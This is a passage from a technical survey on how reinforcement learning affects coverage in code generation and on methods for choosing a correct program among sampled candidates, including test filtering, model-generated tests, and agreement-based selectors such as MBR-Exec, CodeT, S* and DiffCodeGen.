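In the same run, the untrained model had a pass@256 of 22.8%, mostly because it rarely produced a validly formatted answer. Training first widened coverage and then narrowed it, so whether training seems to widen or narrow coverage depends on which checkpoint is used for comparison. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that coverage narrows early and expands later, which does not fit the runs described here.

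### The evidence from code

The main counterevidence to Yue and colleagues comes from programming. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning first on mathematics and then on code. On a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, it beat its starting model by about ten points at every k from 1 to 1,024. It also solved 23 problems that the starting model had failed in 64 tries. That count alone would be weak evidence, since a problem with p = 0.01 goes unsolved in 64 tries about half the time, but the lead at every k up to 1,024 is stronger evidence. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports a similar result with a stronger starting model, which failed over ten problems on each of two sets that the trained model solved.

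The starting model alone can't explain the disagreement. DeepCoder, one of the two coding models in which Yue and colleagues saw coverage fall, began from the same 14-billion-parameter model as the larger AceReason-Nemotron, whose coverage rose. The training data may matter. The AceReason-Nemotron team found wrong programs that passed all the tests in DeepCoder's training set, and when they added problems from such sources to their own training, accuracy dropped midway. But they did not measure the effect on pass@k, and they published the pass@k curve up to 1,024 samples only for the smaller AceReason-Nemotron.

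Work from 2026 is still divided. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), reinforcement learning on competitive programming raised the model's pass@256 to about 73%, well above its level before training. The paper's explanation is that programming has a richer space of solutions than mathematics and that running code gives a better training signal.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a model before and after training on mathematics and code, using 1,024 samples for each of 377 CodeContests problems. The starting model solved 238 problems and the trained model solved 228, having lost 22 and gained 12. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of a decline. It is stronger evidence that training changes which problems the model can solve. On one problem, the trained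 model was correct in 74 of its 1,024 samples and the starting model in none.

Le Bronnec and colleagues provide the broadest comparison on code, with three models and three sets of tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by an average of 9.5 points and pass@100 by 10.6, so the oracle gap stayed about the same. Other studies found losses at 1,024 samples, but Le Bronnec and colleagues used far fewer, so both results could be true.

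### Training for a better pool

Ordinary training rewards every correct program, so eight copies of one solution receive as much reward as eight different ones. An alternative rewards a group of sampled programs if any of them is correct, and credits a program only if the group would have failed without it. If two programs in a group are correct, neither gets credit, which removes the incentive to repeat a safe solution. A variant called PKPO averages this credit over all the smaller groups that can be drawn from the sample.

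Le Bronnec and colleagues compared both with a more direct method. They kept the ordinary reward and added a penalty for near-copies, which they detected with JPlag, a tool for catching plagiarism in programming courses. JPlag ignores changes such as renamed variables. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on CodeContests and TACO, another set of contest problems:

| Reward | CodeContests pass@1 | CodeContests pass@100 | TACO pass@1 | TACO pass@100 |
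|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every correct program | 17.4% | 45.6% | 29.2% | 58.5% |
| Any correct program in the group | 13.5% | 47.6% | 15.8% | 54.1% |
| PKPO | 15.0% | 45.6% | 25.5% | 64.7% |
| Every correct program, minus near-copies | 20.3% | 47.7% | 30.3% | 68.7% |

Rewarding the group made single tries much worse and did not reliably improve coverage. The penalty for near-copies gave the best scores in all four columns, although its lead in CodeContests pass@100 is negligible. Variety is useful only alongside correctness, because a model trained on the penalty alone wrote diverse programs that failed.

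A bad reward can also reduce coverage. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, trained models on problems without tests by rewarding programs whose outputs agreed with the majority. For Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench, pass@1 rose from 25.6% to 26.3%, but pass@16 fell from 34.6% to 29.1%. When they instead only discouraged the programs that agreed least, and capped the randomness of the output, pass@1 rose to 35.1% and pass@16 to 50.9%.

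### How much is left for a selector

A single task adds 1 − (1 − p)^k − p to the oracle gap. With 100 samples, a task with p = 0.95 adds 5 points, because a random pick is nearly always right. A task with p = 0.0001 adds about 1 point, because the pool rarely contains a correct program. Tasks with p near 0.05 add the most, about 94 points each. On such a task, the selector has to find about five correct programs among 95 wrong ones, which is a problem for any rule that selects the most common answer.

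Training that raises p from 0.05 to 0.95 therefore removes most of what selection could have added. Strong models have little left to gain from selection on easier benchmarks. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 solved 83.8% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder relative of LiveCodeBench, with one program per problem, so even a perfect selector could add at most 16.2 percentage points.

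Harder tasks leave more room for extra samples to help. Ficek and colleagues also used the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students with a total of 600 points and partial credit for solving parts of a problem. They compared the average score from one program per problem with the score from 200, taking the best result on each part. Before extra training on contest problems, their smaller model scored 130 with one program and 272 with 200. After the training, it scored 291 and 461, so the gap grew from 142 points to 170. Most of the improvement from training came from imitating a stronger model's solutions rather than from reinforcement learning. Their larger model scored 304 with one program and 505 with 200, so about a third of the available points depended on having more samples and selecting the right ones.

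## Filtering candidates with given and generated tests

Filtering works because a program that fails a correct test is wrong. Passing a test shows only that the program gave the expected output for one input within the time limit, and the program may still fail on any other input.

### How the filter works

The filter runs each candidate in a sandbox with limits on time and memory, because a generated program may loop forever. Li and colleagues used the limits from each contest problem. Contests set these limits to rule out slow algorithms, but the inputs in example tests are usually so small that slow programs finish in time.

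The filter then compares the program's output with the expected output. AlphaCode's checker ignored differences in capitalization and spacing, so it didn't reject a program for printing "Yes" instead of "YES". It also accepted decimal numbers that were off by less than 0.00001. The team examined accepted programs by hand and found none that had passed because of this leniency.

About a quarter of the validation problems had several right answers. Li and colleagues identified them by looking for tests on which correct human solutions gave different outputs. For these problems, the checker accepted only the most common human answer, so it rejected correct programs that gave another. But accepting every answer that a human solution gave let through many more wrong programs.

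Some programs need to be checked more than once during a test. The controller programs in *Compilation Is Not Correctness* repeatedly read inputs and update outputs, and a wrong output can disappear a few cycles later. Checking every cycle revealed 157 failures in one set of programs, and checking only the last cycle of each test would have missed 98 of them.

The selector also needs a rule for which programs to keep. AlphaCode kept only those that passed every example test, and when none did, it submitted nothing. This rule suits tests that are almost certainly right. When some tests may be wrong, the selector can instead return the program that passes the most tests. This always produces an answer, and a correct program can still be chosen after failing a faulty test. A selector can also combine the two rules by keeping only the programs that pass every example test, then choosing the one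 that passes the most generated tests.

Ties are common under both rules because there are often few tests and many candidates behave alike. The selector can break a tie at random or compare how the tied programs behave on new inputs.

CycleGen, the system from the controller study, has a rule for each of these situations. It ranks the programs that compile by the following criteria, using each one only to break ties in the one before:

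1. whether the program runs to the end of every test
2. how many tests it passes
3. how few of its individual output values are wrong
4. how early the model generated it

If the tests are unusable, CycleGen returns the first program that compiles. If nothing compiles, it returns the first program anyway.

### How often wrong programs pass

Li and colleagues audited accepted solutions to problems from HumanEval, CodeContests and APPS, an older collection of programming problems, and judged about 30% of the HumanEval solutions wrong. For each set, they randomly picked 50 problems that their one-billion-parameter model had apparently solved, and read one accepted program per problem. They audited CodeContests twice, before and after adding tests.

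| Problem set | Tests per problem | Samples per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 30% | – |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

The 4% is two programs out of 50, so the true rate could be above 10%. But the drop from 62% is far too large to be due to chance.

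To add tests, the team changed existing inputs slightly, for example by raising a number by one or swapping two letters. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped problems that still had fewer than five tests, or whose tests all had the same answer. This method can't be used to select among candidates, because there are no known correct solutions to run at that stage.

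The added tests were much less effective at rejecting slow programs. Of the 50 accepted programs in the last row, 21 gave correct answers but were too slow for the contest. Codeforces truncates tests longer than about 400 characters, so the dataset lacked many of the large inputs that expose slow algorithms, and making small changes to short inputs doesn't produce them.

The share of accepted programs that are wrong depends on the share of candidates that are correct, as well as on the tests. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 candidates are correct, 25 wrong ones pass, and about 5% of the accepted programs are wrong. If only 10 are correct, about 50 wrong ones pass, and about 83% of the accepted programs are wrong. Tests that are adequate for a strong model can therefore accept mostly wrong programs from a weak one.

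For this reason, some later audits measure the tests by running them on human submissions known to be right or wrong. *CodeContests+* (2025), which describes a rebuilt set of tests for the same problems, used up to 100 right and 100 wrong submissions per problem. According to *CodeContests-O* (2026), the original CodeContests tests reject 81.5% of wrong submissions. Its improved tests reject 90.9%, but they also reject more than a tenth of correct submissions. Faulty tests are a likely reason for these wrong rejections. In a sample of 2,000 problems, *CodeHacker* (2026) found that only 71.4% of the original CodeContests tests had inputs that obeyed the problem's rules.

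HumanEval's tests were weak too. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, increased the average number of tests per problem from about 10 to 764. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its programs that passed the original tests was wrong. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a program that was supposed to return the values two lists share, in sorted order. The program sorted the values and then converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. The values happened to come out in the right order on the original tests, but an added test with the values 6, 8 and 1 exposed the mistake.

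The number of tests mattered less than which mistakes they caught. Liu and colleagues picked about 16 tests per problem that together caught nearly all the wrong programs, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on them. When they picked tests only to run every branch of the reference solution, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, almost as high as on the original tests. Tests can therefore run every line of a program and still miss most of its mistakes.

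They also found mistakes in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One solution rejected 31 December 1999 as an invalid date because it was missing a pair of brackets. Expected outputs usually come from a reference solution, so a mistake in that solution can make a test reject correct programs.

Even tests written by professional problem setters accept some wrong programs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the statement and one correct solution for each of 106 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. The agents wrote up to 50 inputs per problem without seeing the official tests or the programs being checked. Among 20,375 programs that the official tests had accepted, one agent's inputs exposed 589 wrong ones. Five agents together exposed 906, so at least 4.4% of the accepted programs were wrong.

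Estimates for LiveCodeBench are similar. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 model-repaired programs that passed the tests but differed from the reference solution, and found 4 of them wrong (1.9%). It also cites an earlier check of 101 programs that put the rate at 6.5%. More wrong programs pass when only some of a benchmark's tests are used. In *OJBench* (2025), another contest benchmark, every model's score fell as the number of tests grew.

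All these rates are for hidden tests, but a selector usually has only the example tests. Xie and colleagues also had several models write 1,964 programs for 41 new Codeforces problems. Of these, 596 passed the example tests, but at least 63 of those (11%) gave wrong answers or crashed on other valid inputs. More tests could catch such programs, but a person or a program has to write them.

### What a generated test has to get right

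A useful generated test needs both an input that exposes a mistake and the correct output for that input. *DuET* (2026) describes finding the output as the harder part. Software can produce inputs in bulk, but predicting the correct outputs means solving the problem for each input without a program known to be correct.

If a test's input doesn't expose any errors, wrong programs pass as well as correct ones, and selection is no worse than without the test. If the expected output is wrong, every correct program fails, and a wrong program may pass.

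Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, use the example of a function that finds the next palindrome after a given number. A palindrome reads the same in both directions, so the answer for 120 is 121 and the answer for 123 is 131. Suppose that a model has written three candidates for this task:

- A starts at the next number and counts up until it finds a palindrome.
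- B copies the first half of the digits, reversed, over the second half.
- C works like A but starts at the given number itself.

Only A is correct. The selector has one example test, for 120, and the model generates four more, one of which has a wrong expected output:

| Input | Expected output | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (example test) | 121 | 121 | 121 | 121 |
| 123 | 131 | 131 | 121 | 131 |
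| 131 | 131 (should be 141) | 141 | 131 | 131 |
| 99 | 101 | 101 | 99 | 99 |
| 44 | 55 | 55 | 44 | 44 |

With only the first three tests, a strict filter removes A and B and returns C, which is wrong. Counting passes gives the same result, because C passes all three tests and A passes two. The faulty test lists 131 as its own next palindrome, and C contains the same mistake. Shared errors like this are a risk when one model writes both the programs and the tests, since both may contain the same misreading of the task.

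With all five tests, A passes four, C passes three and B passes two, so choosing the candidate that passes the most tests returns A, the correct program. The strict filter rejects all three candidates because each fails at least one test.

The AtCoder audit had the same problem on a larger scale. Xie and colleagues took their expected outputs from eight accepted human solutions per problem. On one problem, those solutions gave the wrong output for one input, so 123 correct programs failed. The team caught the mistake by comparing outputs across a larger group of accepted programs. They also discarded 1,094 other apparent discoveries, more than the 906 they confirmed, because the programs had failed only on inputs that broke the problem's rules. Failing on such an input doesn't show that a program is wrong, since a correct program may do anything there.

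Tests written by models often have a wrong expected output or fail to expose a program's mistakes. In *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), a model wrote tests for candidate programs on APPS, and 1,039 of these tests could be checked against a correct solution. About 24% had a wrong expected output. Only 13% had a correct expected output and also exposed a mistake in the program they targeted, though some of those programs were presumably correct and had no mistake to find.

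Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, measured how much wrong expected outputs weaken generated tests. Qwen3.5-9B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, wrote five tests per problem from the problem statement alone. If every expected output had been correct, the tests would have exposed 24.1% of a collection of wrong programs. The tests that did have correct outputs exposed 12.2%, about half as many.

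Making generated tests more accurate can make them less likely to expose wrong programs, and vice versa. When Liang and colleagues trained a model with rewards for valid, correct tests but none for catching wrong programs, the share of correct tests rose from 28.6% to 47.0%. But the share of wrong programs that its test inputs could expose fell to 21.6%, because the model chose easier inputs. Prasad and colleagues observed the same trade-off without training. The inputs most likely to expose a mistake tend to be unusual cases, whose outputs are harder to predict.

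Detection rates also depend heavily on which wrong programs are tested. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025), one test-generation method caught nearly all the wrong programs in a large collection but only about half in a smaller one, whose programs were chosen to fail in different ways. Many wrong programs fail almost any reasonable test, and these inflate the average detection rate. Liang and colleagues used problems from the smaller, harder collection, which partly explains their low figures.

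Letting the model run code helps it write better test inputs. Xie and colleagues had the same model generate tests in a single request and as an agent that could run its code. With 50 inputs per problem, the agent's tests caught 90% of a set of wrong programs, compared with 67% for the tests from the single request. Without running code, the model could not tell whether its inputs were valid. The agent also had a correct solution to work from, which is not available when selecting among candidate programs.

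Prasad and colleagues had the model predict each output eight times and kept a test only if more than half of the predictions agreed. This removes occasional reasoning errors, but not a misreading that affects most of the predictions.

### Training models to write tests

In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write both programs and tests. They used problems with a known correct solution, so the training software could check any test by running that solution.

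In the first stage, a test earned a reward if its expected output was correct and it wasn't a copy of an example test. This reward alone would encourage trivial tests. In the second stage, the model received a wrong program it had recently written, and a test earned a reward only if the correct solution passed it and the wrong program failed it. Starting with the second stage didn't work, because the smaller model almost never earned a reward. Xu, Zhang and colleagues therefore switched stages once about 75% of the tests were correct.

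One problem asks for the largest possible number of draws during a football match, given the score at certain moments. The trained model generated a test with the scores 0–0, 2–2 and 3–3, for which the answer is four. The wrong program counted the 2–2 draw twice and returned five.

At selection time there is no correct solution to check against. The model looks at each candidate and writes one test aimed at it, and the system runs every candidate on all the tests. It returns the candidate C with the highest pass count:

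S(C) = the number of tests (I, O) for which C, given input I, returns output O

Whether this works depends on α, the share of tests with a wrong expected output, and δ, the share that have a correct expected output and expose the wrong program that is hardest to expose. A correct program loses a point on at most α of the tests, and every wrong program loses one on at least δ. If δ is larger than α, the correct program's lead grows on average with the number of tests. In the palindrome example, one of the four generated tests is wrong and two expose C, so A wins. With only the first two generated tests, one is wrong and neither exposes C, so C wins.

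For N candidates and K independent tests, with at least one correct candidate in the pool and δ > α, Xu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of choosing a wrong program is at most

(N − 1) · exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2)

The formula shows which quantities matter, but the bound is too loose to be very informative for pools of the size they used. With 16 candidates and 16 tests, it is below 1 only if δ exceeds α by more than 0.58. With a difference of 0.2, it falls below 5% only with about 285 tests. Real selectors can do much better because the proof assumes the worst case.

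The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench and on TACO, which also supplied the training problems. Each pool had 32 candidates on LiveCodeBench and 16 on TACO.

| Model and problem set | pass@1 | Generated tests only | Example and generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, TACO | 14.4% | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| After training, TACO | 24.1% | 35.4% | 39.4% |
| Before training, LiveCodeBench | 28.6% | 43.0% | 46.2% |
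| After training, LiveCodeBench | 37.0% | 48.8% | 54.8% |

On TACO, generated tests added 4.3 points before training and 11.3 after. On LiveCodeBench, the gain fell from 14.5 points before training to 11.8 after, but the trained model also wrote better programs, which left less room for selection to help. Generated tests added little where example tests were available; filtering with example tests alone already gave the trained model 36.3% on TACO.

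A comparison on the same trained model's programs is stronger evidence that test quality matters. Selecting with tests from CodeRM-8B, which others had trained separately to write tests, gave 23.7% on TACO, slightly worse than choosing a program at random. Selecting with the trained model's own tests gave 35.4%. On LiveCodeBench, CodeRM-8B's tests gave 41.7% and the model's own gave 48.8%.

Training on programs alone was not enough for the smaller model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. After ordinary training on code, the model gained only 0.8 points on TACO from using its own tests, rising from 11.2% to 11.9%. After training only on tests, it gained 7.5 points, rising from 7.9% to 15.4%. After training on both, it gained 8.2 points and reached the highest score, 20.5%.

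Generating four tests per candidate instead of one raised the larger model's score further, from 35.4% to 36.4% on TACO and from 48.8% to 50.5% on LiveCodeBench. Each test used about a third as many tokens as a program.

### Generated tests for industrial controllers

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* describes in unusual detail what goes wrong when a model without special training writes the tests. In CycleGen, the same model writes the tests and the programs, but it writes the tests first and in a separate session, so it can't copy from one to the other. It then writes five programs and gets one chance to repair each program that doesn't compile. Eight models each attempted 301 tasks, for a total of 2,408 pools of programs.

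A pilot study of 24 tasks checked whether the generated tests were correct. Among the test suites that ran properly on the correct program, 84% of the expected results were right, but because each suite contains many of them, only 54% of the suites were entirely right. A filter that required programs to pass every test would therefore have rejected a correct program almost half the time, which is a good reason for CycleGen to rank programs instead.

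Ranking programs by the tests solved 83.3% of the tasks, compared with 81.7% for returning the first program that compiled. Ranking solved 49 tasks that the first compiling program failed and failed 10 that it solved, a net gain of 39. A perfect selector could have gained 108, so ranking achieved 36% of the possible improvement. The tests increased token use by about half.

In the other 69 cases, the pool contained a usable correct program and CycleGen returned a wrong one:

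| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The wrong program passed more tests | 21 |
| The tests did not run properly | 16 |
| The two programs tied, and the wrong one came first | 15 |
| There were no usable tests | 10 |
| Both passed equally many tests, but the wrong one had fewer wrong output values | 7 |

In 28 of these cases, the results favoured the wrong program. In another 26, CycleGen had no reliable results to use. In 13 of the 15 ties, the correct and the wrong program gave identical outputs on every test, so separating them would have required new inputs, not just corrected expected outputs.

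Generating more programs did not make up for weak tests. Increasing the number of programs from three to five solved 21 more tasks and used 36% more tokens. Increasing it from five to eight used another 39% more tokens and solved four fewer tasks, although the oracle's score rose. The tests stayed the same, so each extra candidate was also another chance for a wrong program to score as well as a correct one.

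## Choosing among survivors by comparing their behaviour

Several candidate programs often pass every test but still behave differently on other inputs. The selector can run them all on new inputs and choose a program whose outputs match those of many others, without needing to know the correct outputs.

In mathematics, a selector can count how often each final answer appears. A vote among programs has to count their outputs, because two programs can do the same thing with different code. Hu therefore treats an exact vote over program text as little more than a fallback.

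### Returning the program that agrees most

AlphaCode used clusters to spread ten submissions over different behaviours. A system that returns only one program has to bet on one behaviour. Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, introduced an early rule for this called MBR-Exec. The name comes from minimum Bayes risk, a statistical rule that picks the answer with the lowest expected error. MBR-Exec works as follows:

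1. Run every candidate on the same inputs.
2. Give each pair of candidates a loss of 0 if their outputs match on every input, and 1 otherwise. A program that crashes matches nothing, not even another crash.
3. Add up each candidate's losses against the rest of the pool, and return the candidate with the lowest total. If several tie, return the one the model considers most probable.

In a pool of N candidates, a program in a cluster of m has a total of N − m, because it disagrees with every candidate outside its cluster. Programs in the largest cluster therefore have the lowest total, so MBR-Exec amounts to a majority vote over behaviours.

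Shi and colleagues tested the rule on an early Codex model with 25 candidates per task. The rule scored 63.6% on Spider, a set of questions to translate into database queries, compared with 48.5% for a single sampled query. It scored 58.2% on the Python tasks in MBPP. They ran each program on one input. Using two inputs raised the MBPP score, and adding a third made no significant difference.

Agreement does not explain the whole gain. On Spider, a simpler method did better than MBR-Exec by discarding the queries that failed to run and returning the most probable of the rest.

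MBR-Exec worked best at sampling temperatures below 0.5. Near 1.0, every selector's score dropped sharply on both sets of tasks. A selector that relies on agreement needs correct programs to be common in the pool, and a high temperature makes them rarer.

### When the largest cluster is correct

As the pool of candidates for a task grows, each behaviour's share of the pool approaches its probability of appearing in a single sample, so the largest cluster will be the most probable behaviour. Choosing from the largest cluster is therefore right in the long run only if correct behaviour is more probable than any single wrong behaviour. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that a perfect selector, with enough samples, needs only a probability of correct behaviour above zero.

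Correct behaviour can win a vote without a majority if it is more common than each wrong behaviour. If a sampled program has a 40% chance of being correct, correct behaviour wins when three different bugs have a 20% chance each, but loses when a single bug has a 60% chance. pass@1 is 40% in both cases. In the second case, accuracy falls towards zero as the number of votes grows, according to *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026).

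Now suppose that 5% of a model's programs for a task are correct, 8% share one bug, and the remaining 87% are all wrong in different ways. These are the chances of solving the task:

| Candidates | One program from the largest cluster | One from each of the ten largest clusters | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 11% | 40% | 40% |
| 50 | 27% | 76% | 92% |
| 100 | 20% | 97% | 99% |
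| 1,000 | 0.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 50 candidates, the correct programs sometimes outnumber those with the shared bug by chance. With 1,000, about 50 programs are correct and 80 have the bug, so a single submission from the largest cluster is almost always wrong, and more sampling won't help. Ten submissions are easily enough to solve the task because the correct cluster is the second largest.

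As more samples are drawn, the accuracy of voting on a benchmark approaches the share of tasks on which the most common answer is correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this ceiling "a wall, not a slowdown". *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) had already reported that accuracy from voting on mathematics answers levelled off quickly while pass@k kept rising.

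When correct behaviour is only slightly more probable than the most common bug, it takes many samples for the correct cluster to be reliably larger than the bug's. If correct behaviour has a probability of 5% and the bug 3%, about 540 candidates give the correct cluster a 95% chance of being larger. If the bug's probability is 4%, it takes about 2,400. Halving the difference between the probabilities therefore roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. Consistent with this, *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that voting needs a number of samples proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is that difference.

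More varied sampling can therefore raise coverage without improving a vote. Suppose a new prompt raises the chance of sampling a correct program from zero to 2% on many tasks. A perfect selector would gain a lot, but a vote gains only on tasks where every incorrect behaviour appears in less than 2% of samples. If the added variety also makes correct programs less likely on other tasks, the vote gets worse.

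Which programs end up in a cluster together depends on the inputs used to compare them. If none of the inputs exposes a bug, programs with that bug join the same cluster as the correct ones. If that cluster wins the vote, the program chosen from it may still be wrong.

### Counting tests as well as programs

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, combined agreement among programs with generated tests. The same model writes both the programs and the tests, and the system then chooses as follows:

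1. Run every program on every generated test.
2. Group the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
3. Score each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass.
4. Return a program from the group with the highest score.

These groups are coarser than behaviour clusters. Two programs that fail the same tests end up together even if their wrong outputs are different.

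In practice, Chen, Zhang and colleagues used the square root of the number of programs, which gives the tests more weight. This decided one of their own examples, a task to remove the vowels from a string:

| Group | Programs | Tests passed | Programs × tests | √programs × tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 31 | 170 | 5,270 | 947 |
| Forgets capital letters | 41 | 147 | 6,027 | 941 |

Ranking the groups by the plain product would have selected the wrong one, while using the square root narrowly selected the correct one. Counting only the tests would have failed on another task, which was to detect whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. Six wrong programs that just checked for withdrawals passed 255 tests, while the 79 correct programs passed 248.

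The table compares these rules on HumanEval. The selectors chose from 100 candidates per problem, and "one program" is the model's output at temperature zero.

| Codex model | One program | Most programs | Most tests | CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5% | 41.2% | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| code-davinci-001 | 39.0% | 44.4% | 35.0% | 50.2% |
| code-davinci-002 | 47.0% | 55.9% | 58.4% | 65.8% |

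For the two weaker models, counting tests alone was worse than not selecting. The strongest model wrote better tests, and for it counting tests beat counting programs. Combining the two counts was best for all three models.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tried clustering by outputs alone, as AlphaCode had done, and this scored 55.1% with the strongest model. They blame trivial programs, such as ones that return 0 whatever the input. These give the same outputs, so they can form a large cluster, but they rarely pass the generated tests. On CodeContests, about 92 of every 1,000 programs returned a constant or their input.

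On 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, code-cushman-001 had written a correct program but CodeT still ranked another group first. One of these problems asks whether the length of a string is a prime number. Twenty programs that treated 1 as prime passed 205 tests and outscored nine correct programs that passed 222. On CodeContests, filtering 1,000 candidates with an example test gave a selected accuracy of 9.9%, and applying CodeT to the survivors gave 9.6%. The generated tests for these harder problems were too poor to help.

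MBR-Exec and CodeT date from 2022 and used models far weaker than current ones, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. Researchers still use CodeT as a baseline.

### Writing inputs to separate two programs

Any rule that rewards large groups can lose a correct program that few others agree with. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S\*: Test Time Scaling for Code Generation*, described a selector that gives no weight to cluster size. After filtering with the example tests, S\* does the following:

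1. Have a model write some inputs, run the programs on them, and cluster the programs by their outputs.
2. For each pair of clusters, take one program from each and ask a model for inputs on which the two will behave differently.
3. Run both programs on those inputs and show the model the results. The model picks the better program, and that program's cluster earns a point.
4. Return a random program from the cluster with the most points.

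To write a test, a model has to work out the correct output by itself, but here it only has to judge between the outputs of two programs on an input chosen to make them differ. In the example with 5% correct programs and 8% sharing a bug, the buggy cluster's larger size would give it no advantage. The disadvantage is the number of comparisons, since 16 candidates that all behave differently form 120 pairs.

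The best-known S\* results reflect repair as well as selection, because each candidate first goes through up to two rounds of debugging on the example tests. On LiveCodeBench, the full system raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 69.1% to 85.7% with 16 candidates. Majority voting without repair reached 75.8%. On CodeContests, o1-mini went from 32.7% to 48.5%, and a perfect selector would have scored 58.2% with the repaired candidates.

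To isolate selection, Li, Cao and colleagues compared four ways of choosing among eight repaired candidates. These are the averages over four models on a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems:

| Selector, after filtering with example tests | Selected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.8% |
| Most generated tests passed | 55.3% |
| Model compares the code of two programs | 55.7% |
| S\* | 57.5% |

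The paper concludes that generated tests brought no improvement, but the 53.1% average it reports for them doesn't match its own results for the four models. S\* came first with every model, but it led the next-best selector by 0.5 to 2.2 points, and each experiment ran only once. The evidence that S\* selects better than generated tests is therefore modest.

### Finding inputs by fuzzing

S\* needs a model to write inputs and judge outputs for every pair of clusters, which is slow and expensive. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, replaced these calls with a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on a stream of randomly altered inputs. The fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a part of the code that earlier inputs had missed. Their system, DiffCodeGen, uses no example tests:

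1. Sample 18 candidates and fuzz one of them for a minute.
2. Run all 18 on the inputs that the fuzzer kept.
3. For each pair of candidates, calculate a distance, which is the share of inputs on which their results differ.
4. Start with each candidate in its own group, and keep merging the two groups with the smallest average distance until only two are left.
5. From the larger group, return the candidate with the smallest total distance to the others in it.

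Some of the fuzzer's inputs will break the task's rules, and correct programs may disagree on them. Such disagreements can split a cluster of correct programs, as they can in AlphaCode. DiffCodeGen compares programs by distance, so correct programs that disagree on a few inputs still stay close together. But a program that fails only on rare inputs also stays close to the correct ones, and DiffCodeGen may return it.

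He and colleagues compared DiffCodeGen with majority voting and with a version of S\* that had no access to example tests. All three chose from 18 candidates on LiveCodeBench:

| Model | One program | Majority vote | S\* without example tests | DiffCodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 29.4% | 37.5% | 35.6% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 44.8% | 50.8% | 46.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 47.4% | 45.5% | 44.2% | 54.0% |
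| GPT-4o mini | 40.9% | 46.6% | 47.7% | 54.4% |

DiffCodeGen beat voting on three of these four models, but the voting baseline may have been weak. In the S\* experiments, majority voting over 16 candidates scored 40.5% for the 7B model and 55.9% for the 32B model on the same version of LiveCodeBench, both higher than DiffCodeGen's scores. One difference is that Li, Cao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the inputs for the vote, while He and colleagues had each model write its own.

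The reductions in time and input tokens are much clearer than the gain in accuracy. With GPT-4o mini, DiffCodeGen took 22 minutes for the whole benchmark, while the version of S\* took 9.9 hours. With the 7B model, DiffCodeGen used 1.1 million input tokens instead of 27.2 million.

Most of the benefit came from the first few candidates. GPT-4.1 nano scored 47.4% with one candidate, 51.9% with four, 53.8% with eight and 54.4% with 18. Splitting the pool into two groups added little. When He and colleagues skipped that step and returned the most central program in the whole pool, the score fell to 53.4%, or about five fewer problems out of 511. The larger group contained 87% of the candidates on average, so the split mostly removed outliers.

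Stronger models gained too, but they had less to gain. GPT-5 nano rose from 88.5% to 91.2% on the same problems.

Fuzzing works well when the input is text or a simple list. If the task is to write a function, a model first has to write a short program that turns the fuzzer's raw bytes into arguments. This step failed on about 5% of such problems, and DiffCodeGen then returned the candidate it had picked for fuzzing. Functions that need an open file, a network connection or an object with its own internal rules are even harder to fuzz. Correct programs that use random numbers or the current time can give different outputs, and DiffCodeGen counts those as disagreements.

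### Finding inputs with a solver

A fuzzer may never hit a rare input on which two programs differ. Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, searched for such inputs deliberately. Their tool runs programs on symbols instead of actual values and records the condition for each branch they take. A solver then looks for values that satisfy these conditions, obey the task's stated limits, and make two programs give different results.

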